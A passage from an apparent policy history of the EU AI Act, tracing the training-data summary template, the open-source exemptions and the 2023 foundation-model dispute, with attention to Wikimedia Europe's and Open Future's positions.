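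Open Future, whose views are much closer to Wikimedia's, also criticised the template. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) notes that the template includes many of Open Future's own ideas, such as the categories of data and the coverage of all training stages, but argues that the Commission watered down the detail under pressure from industry. Developers can describe how they filtered their data in such general terms that researchers learn almost nothing about bias.

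Open Future also found a serious ambiguity in the list of domains. It had proposed separate lists for text, images and video, but the template asks for the top 10% "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", which a company could read as permission to publish one combined list. If a model were trained mainly on text, important sources of images, possibly including Wikimedia Commons, might then be left out. This criticism is consistent with the joint statement, because improving the list of sources does not require listing every work.

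The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open Future worried that companies would present new models as updates of old ones to get the later deadline.

### The push for ISBNs

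In the months before the template appeared, Italy, Spain and Portugal pressed the Commission to require unique identifiers in the summaries, such as ISBNs, which identify editions of books. They claimed this would help to track and limit the use of protected works. It would have solved part of the novelist's problem, since she could have searched a summary for her book's ISBN, but it would have done little for most web pages or photographs, which have no such number. The requirement would also have come close to the item-by-item listing that Wikimedia Europe had opposed in 2023.

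In a monitoring report from the first half of 2025, Dimi did not mention that position and neither supported nor opposed the proposal. He described Wikimedia's interests as conflicting, because the movement cares about tracing information to its sources but is traditionally very sceptical of extending intellectual property rights, or related requirements that make it harder to share knowledge. Dimi also raised the problem of AI models inventing citations, including ISBNs. A list of the books used in training would not prevent this, and volunteers would still have to check the references that people add to Wikipedia. The template that followed does not require ISBNs or any other identifier for individual works.

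## Lighter duties for open-source and non-commercial developers

In their joint statement of October 2023, COMMUNIA, Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe asked negotiators to require transparency about all training data, but with "less onerous burdens" for non-commercial developers, small and medium-sized companies, and models developed with free and open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and share. They argued that heavy duties would keep such developers out of AI and leave it to a few large, well-funded companies.

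Creative Commons made much the same argument a year earlier in *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The argument is mainly about fixed costs, since a company with a legal department can handle paperwork that a volunteer group has nobody to do. The 2023 request was loosely worded, though. Nearly all AI developers use free software to train their models, so the phrase "models developed using" free software would include most closed commercial models. The signatories presumably meant models released under a free licence.

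Wikimedia Europe had worked out a similar position in more detail on the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission's draft excluded free software only "outside the course of a commercial activity", and only in a recital. In April 2023 Wikimedia Europe, EDRi and the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) agreed to ask for duties on those who deploy software on the market instead of on developers. They also wanted an article of the law to exclude non-profits and very small companies that publish or deploy free software. FSFE (2023) warned that the Commission's wording would impose major costs on small and non-profit projects. The final text kept the commercial test but clarified that free software counts as non-commercial if its maker does not monetise it. In January 2024 Dimi and Michele concluded that the law would not harm free software, though they called it "a terrible piece of law". The team's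 reports contain no proposal this detailed for the AI Act.

### How the exemption took shape

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no open-source exemption, but developers who only published a general-purpose model had no duties under it. The draft regulated high-risk uses, regardless of licence.

That changed in 2022, when the Council decided to regulate general-purpose AI directly. Mozilla (2022) quotes its October draft as covering such systems "including as open source software". Alex Engler had already argued in August, in a post for the think tank Brookings (2022), that the plan would create legal liability for open-source models and undermine their development. Open Future's *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems* traces the debate back to this post. The position the Council adopted in December exempted small and medium-sized companies, systems solely for research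 and development, and providers who ruled out high-risk uses, but it had no exemption for open source as such.

Some advocates of openness had doubts about asking for an exemption. Alek Tarkowski (2022), Open Future's director of strategy, wrote on Wikimedia's public policy mailing list that the Brookings post showed why open-source models were valuable but not why the law should exempt them. He saw reasons for stronger governance of open-source AI too, though not necessarily through regulation.

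The Parliament was more receptive. In September 2022 its Legal Affairs Committee proposed exempting open-source AI from the Act until someone sold it, sold services around it or used it for a high-risk purpose. By 23 March 2023 the Parliament's negotiators had drafted an exemption for "free and open-source AI components", meaning software, data and models. Under the draft, sharing components on an open repository would not count as placing them on the market. But the last sentence of the exemption excluded general-purpose models.

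On 14 April eight organisations asked the Parliament's lead negotiators to delete that sentence, in a letter available as Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023). They accepted that commercial and high-risk systems should be regulated. Their most concrete example was EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds language models for researchers to study. It had released 16 models in 154 versions each for one project, so the draft would have required nearly 2,500 registrations in the EU database.

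One of the eight signatories was "Wikimedia", with a link to the Wikimedia Foundation's website. Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023) also gives the name only as "Wikimedia". The link suggests that the Foundation signed, but the Foundation did not name the AI Act among the EU laws it worked on. The Brussels team's reports for April and May covered liability for free software but did not mention the letter. The letter is therefore good evidence that someone in the movement supported the exemption before the joint statement, but weak evidence that Wikimedia Europe did.

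Despite the letter, the Parliament kept the sentence in the position it adopted in June, but referred to "foundation models" instead of general-purpose models.

### Who led the campaign

GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, was probably the most persistent campaigner. Its *How to get AI regulation right for open source* describes work on the Act since 2021, including recommendations to the Parliament for a tailored exemption and a speech in Brussels by GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke. GitHub and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also had a business interest in the outcome because both depend on people sharing their work freely.

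In July 2023 six organisations published the campaign's most detailed proposal, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They were Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, Open Future and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets and models. Neither Wikimedia Europe nor any other Wikimedia organisation signed it. Wikipedia appears in the paper only as an example of what open culture can produce.

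The paper explains why several of the duties the Parliament proposed did not suit volunteer projects. A quality management system assumes a finished product and staff who know the law. Open projects usually borrow computing clusters, and only a cluster's owner can measure the energy it uses. The Parliament also wanted developers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI was an informal group of volunteers with no legal existence for nearly three years, so it is unclear who would have kept it.

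In their paper, the six called for basic duties for all foundation models on the market or in service, covering transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models in commercial use or above some threshold. This request was more modest than the one in April. Open Future stressed in its announcement (2023) that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open-source foundation models.

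### What the final law exempts

The negotiators adopted a two-level scheme much like the paper's, then added an exemption for open-source models. The final Act treats models, such as GPT-4, separately from the systems built on them, such as ChatGPT.

Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned or, like chatbots, subject to transparency duties under Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exception "surprisingly limited". It makes little difference to low-risk systems, which have few duties anyway, and it does not cover the systems with the most duties.

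Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from two of their four main duties. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and information on the model's architecture and use. Models with systemic risk, meaning the most powerful ones, do not qualify.

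Suppose a non-profit releases a language model with 20 billion weights, trained on 5 trillion tokens, and publishes everything that Article 53(2) requires. A common rule of thumb puts the computing power for training at six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × 10²³ operations. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, so this model is at 6% of the threshold. As long as the Commission does not designate it as a systemic risk for other reasons, the non-profit's position is as follows:

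| Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | No |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No |
| An authorised representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere, Article 54 | No |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity, Article 55 | No, and a closed model of this size would not have these duties either |
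| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes |
| Public training-data summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission and national authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes |

Recital 104 explains why the copyright policy and summary requirements still apply. Publishing a model under a free licence does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how they complied with copyright law.

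In the joint statement, Wikimedia Europe asked for lighter burdens in meeting the transparency obligation on training data, but an open licence does not remove that obligation. Small developers get some relief because of their size. Recital 109 calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, and the Commission's 2025 template lets them name fewer of the websites they copied from. But the open-licence exemption in Article 53(2) is the same for large and small companies, so it is poorly suited to reducing market concentration.

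The non-profit could also lose the exemption. Under recital 103, the exemption does not apply to developers who charge for a model or otherwise make money from it, for example by selling technical support. A non-profit that pays its programmers with income from support contracts would have to produce both sets of documentation. Uploading the model to an open repository does not by itself count as making money.

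That last point is weaker than the provision that the Parliament had drafted and the April letter had called essential. Under the Parliament's text, sharing a model on a repository did not count as placing it on the market, but recital 97 of the final Act lists direct downloads as one way of doing so. The definition requires a commercial activity, and the non-profit might still argue that its release is not one. But the definition also covers supply free of charge, so relying on this argument to skip the summary would be risky.

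Research projects have a safer option in the separate exemption for AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Creative Commons welcomed this exemption in *EU Adopts Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). EleutherAI's 16 research models might qualify, but a model that its developer promotes for general use probably would not.

If the non-profit also runs a public chatbot on its model, it must meet the transparency duties of Article 50. If a recruitment company builds the model into a tool for ranking applicants, the company takes on the main high-risk duties. But Article 25 requires suppliers to agree in writing with the maker of a high-risk system on the information and help they will provide. It exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The company could therefore ask the non-profit for information that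 Article 53(2) had excused the non-profit from preparing.

### Does openness replace documentation?

Open Future had campaigned for open-source developers but thought the negotiators had exempted them from the wrong duties. In *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), written a few days after the December deal, its co-founder Paul Keller argued that the two levels of duties already left enough room for open-source projects. The extra exemption removed only transparency and documentation duties, which any well-run open project should easily meet. An open model could therefore be less well documented than a closed one, and companies could use open licences to avoid even the most basic duties. Keller wanted to keep the exemption for systems and delete it for models.

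Recital 102 of the Act treats an open model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Mozilla had argued in 2022 that open-source models come with more information than closed ones and better ways to check it. Anyone can test a model they have downloaded, without depending on its owner for access as they would with a closed model.

This answer is right about testing but much weaker on how a model was developed. The July 2023 paper itself pointed out that understanding an AI system requires knowing how its developers trained it, which the finished system does not show. One of its best examples was Lensa, an app that turned photos of women into sexualised portraits. A reporter could trace the problem to particular images because LAION had published the training dataset. Article 53(2) does not require developers to publish a dataset, and the training-data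 summary would not list individual images.

Some useful information is lost under the exemption. The documentation it waives includes design choices, methods for selecting and cleaning data, and energy use, none of which users can learn from the weights. Regulators and companies building on the model lose the most, because the public would not have seen most of this documentation. Article 53(1)(a) documentation goes to the authorities on request, and Article 53(1)(b) documentation goes to the companies.

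Keller's worry about abuse is harder to assess. A company that wants to avoid documentation has to give away its weights and forgo income from the model, which is a lot to give up to save some paperwork. The final wording also specifies what the licence must allow, unlike the compromise text Keller quoted. Creative Commons was more positive about the December deal and said the treatment of open-source systems was consistent with its own advocacy. Wikimedia Europe does not seem to have taken a position on whether the exemption went too far.

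### The dispute over foundation models

These details mattered only if the Act had binding rules for foundation models, which was in doubt in November 2023. Dimi and Michele reported that the trilogue had stalled and that parliamentary staff had walked out of a meeting with government representatives and Commission officials. The Parliament wanted binding rules, while the Council, led by Germany, France and Italy, wanted obligations only for high-risk foundation models. Spain sought a compromise, but the three countries told it that none was possible on such a fundamental question.

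The team saw Wikimedia as only "a participant in the conversation" and expected no direct or immediate effects. That was accurate about Wikimedia's own legal duties, but the dispute still affected what Wikimedia Europe had asked for a month earlier. If the three governments had prevailed, the non-profit in the example would probably have had no duties for publishing its model, but nobody would have had to publish a training-data summary for an ordinary foundation model. The team did not say in its November report which side it preferred.

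The December deal settled on binding rules, but Germany, France and Italy kept criticising them as over-regulation. In late January 2024, Dimi and Michele reported that member states would vote that Friday on a "take-it-as-is-or-leave-it" text from Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency. The three governments had not decided how to vote. They could not block the text by themselves, because a blocking minority needs at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. They met the population threshold but needed a fourth country, and Austria had not yet confirmed its position.

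Enough governments eventually agreed to the deal. Dimi and Michele wrote in their February report that "the three big ones decided to fall in line". They also summarised the law in that report, but did not mention that most open-source models would be exempt from the documentation duties.
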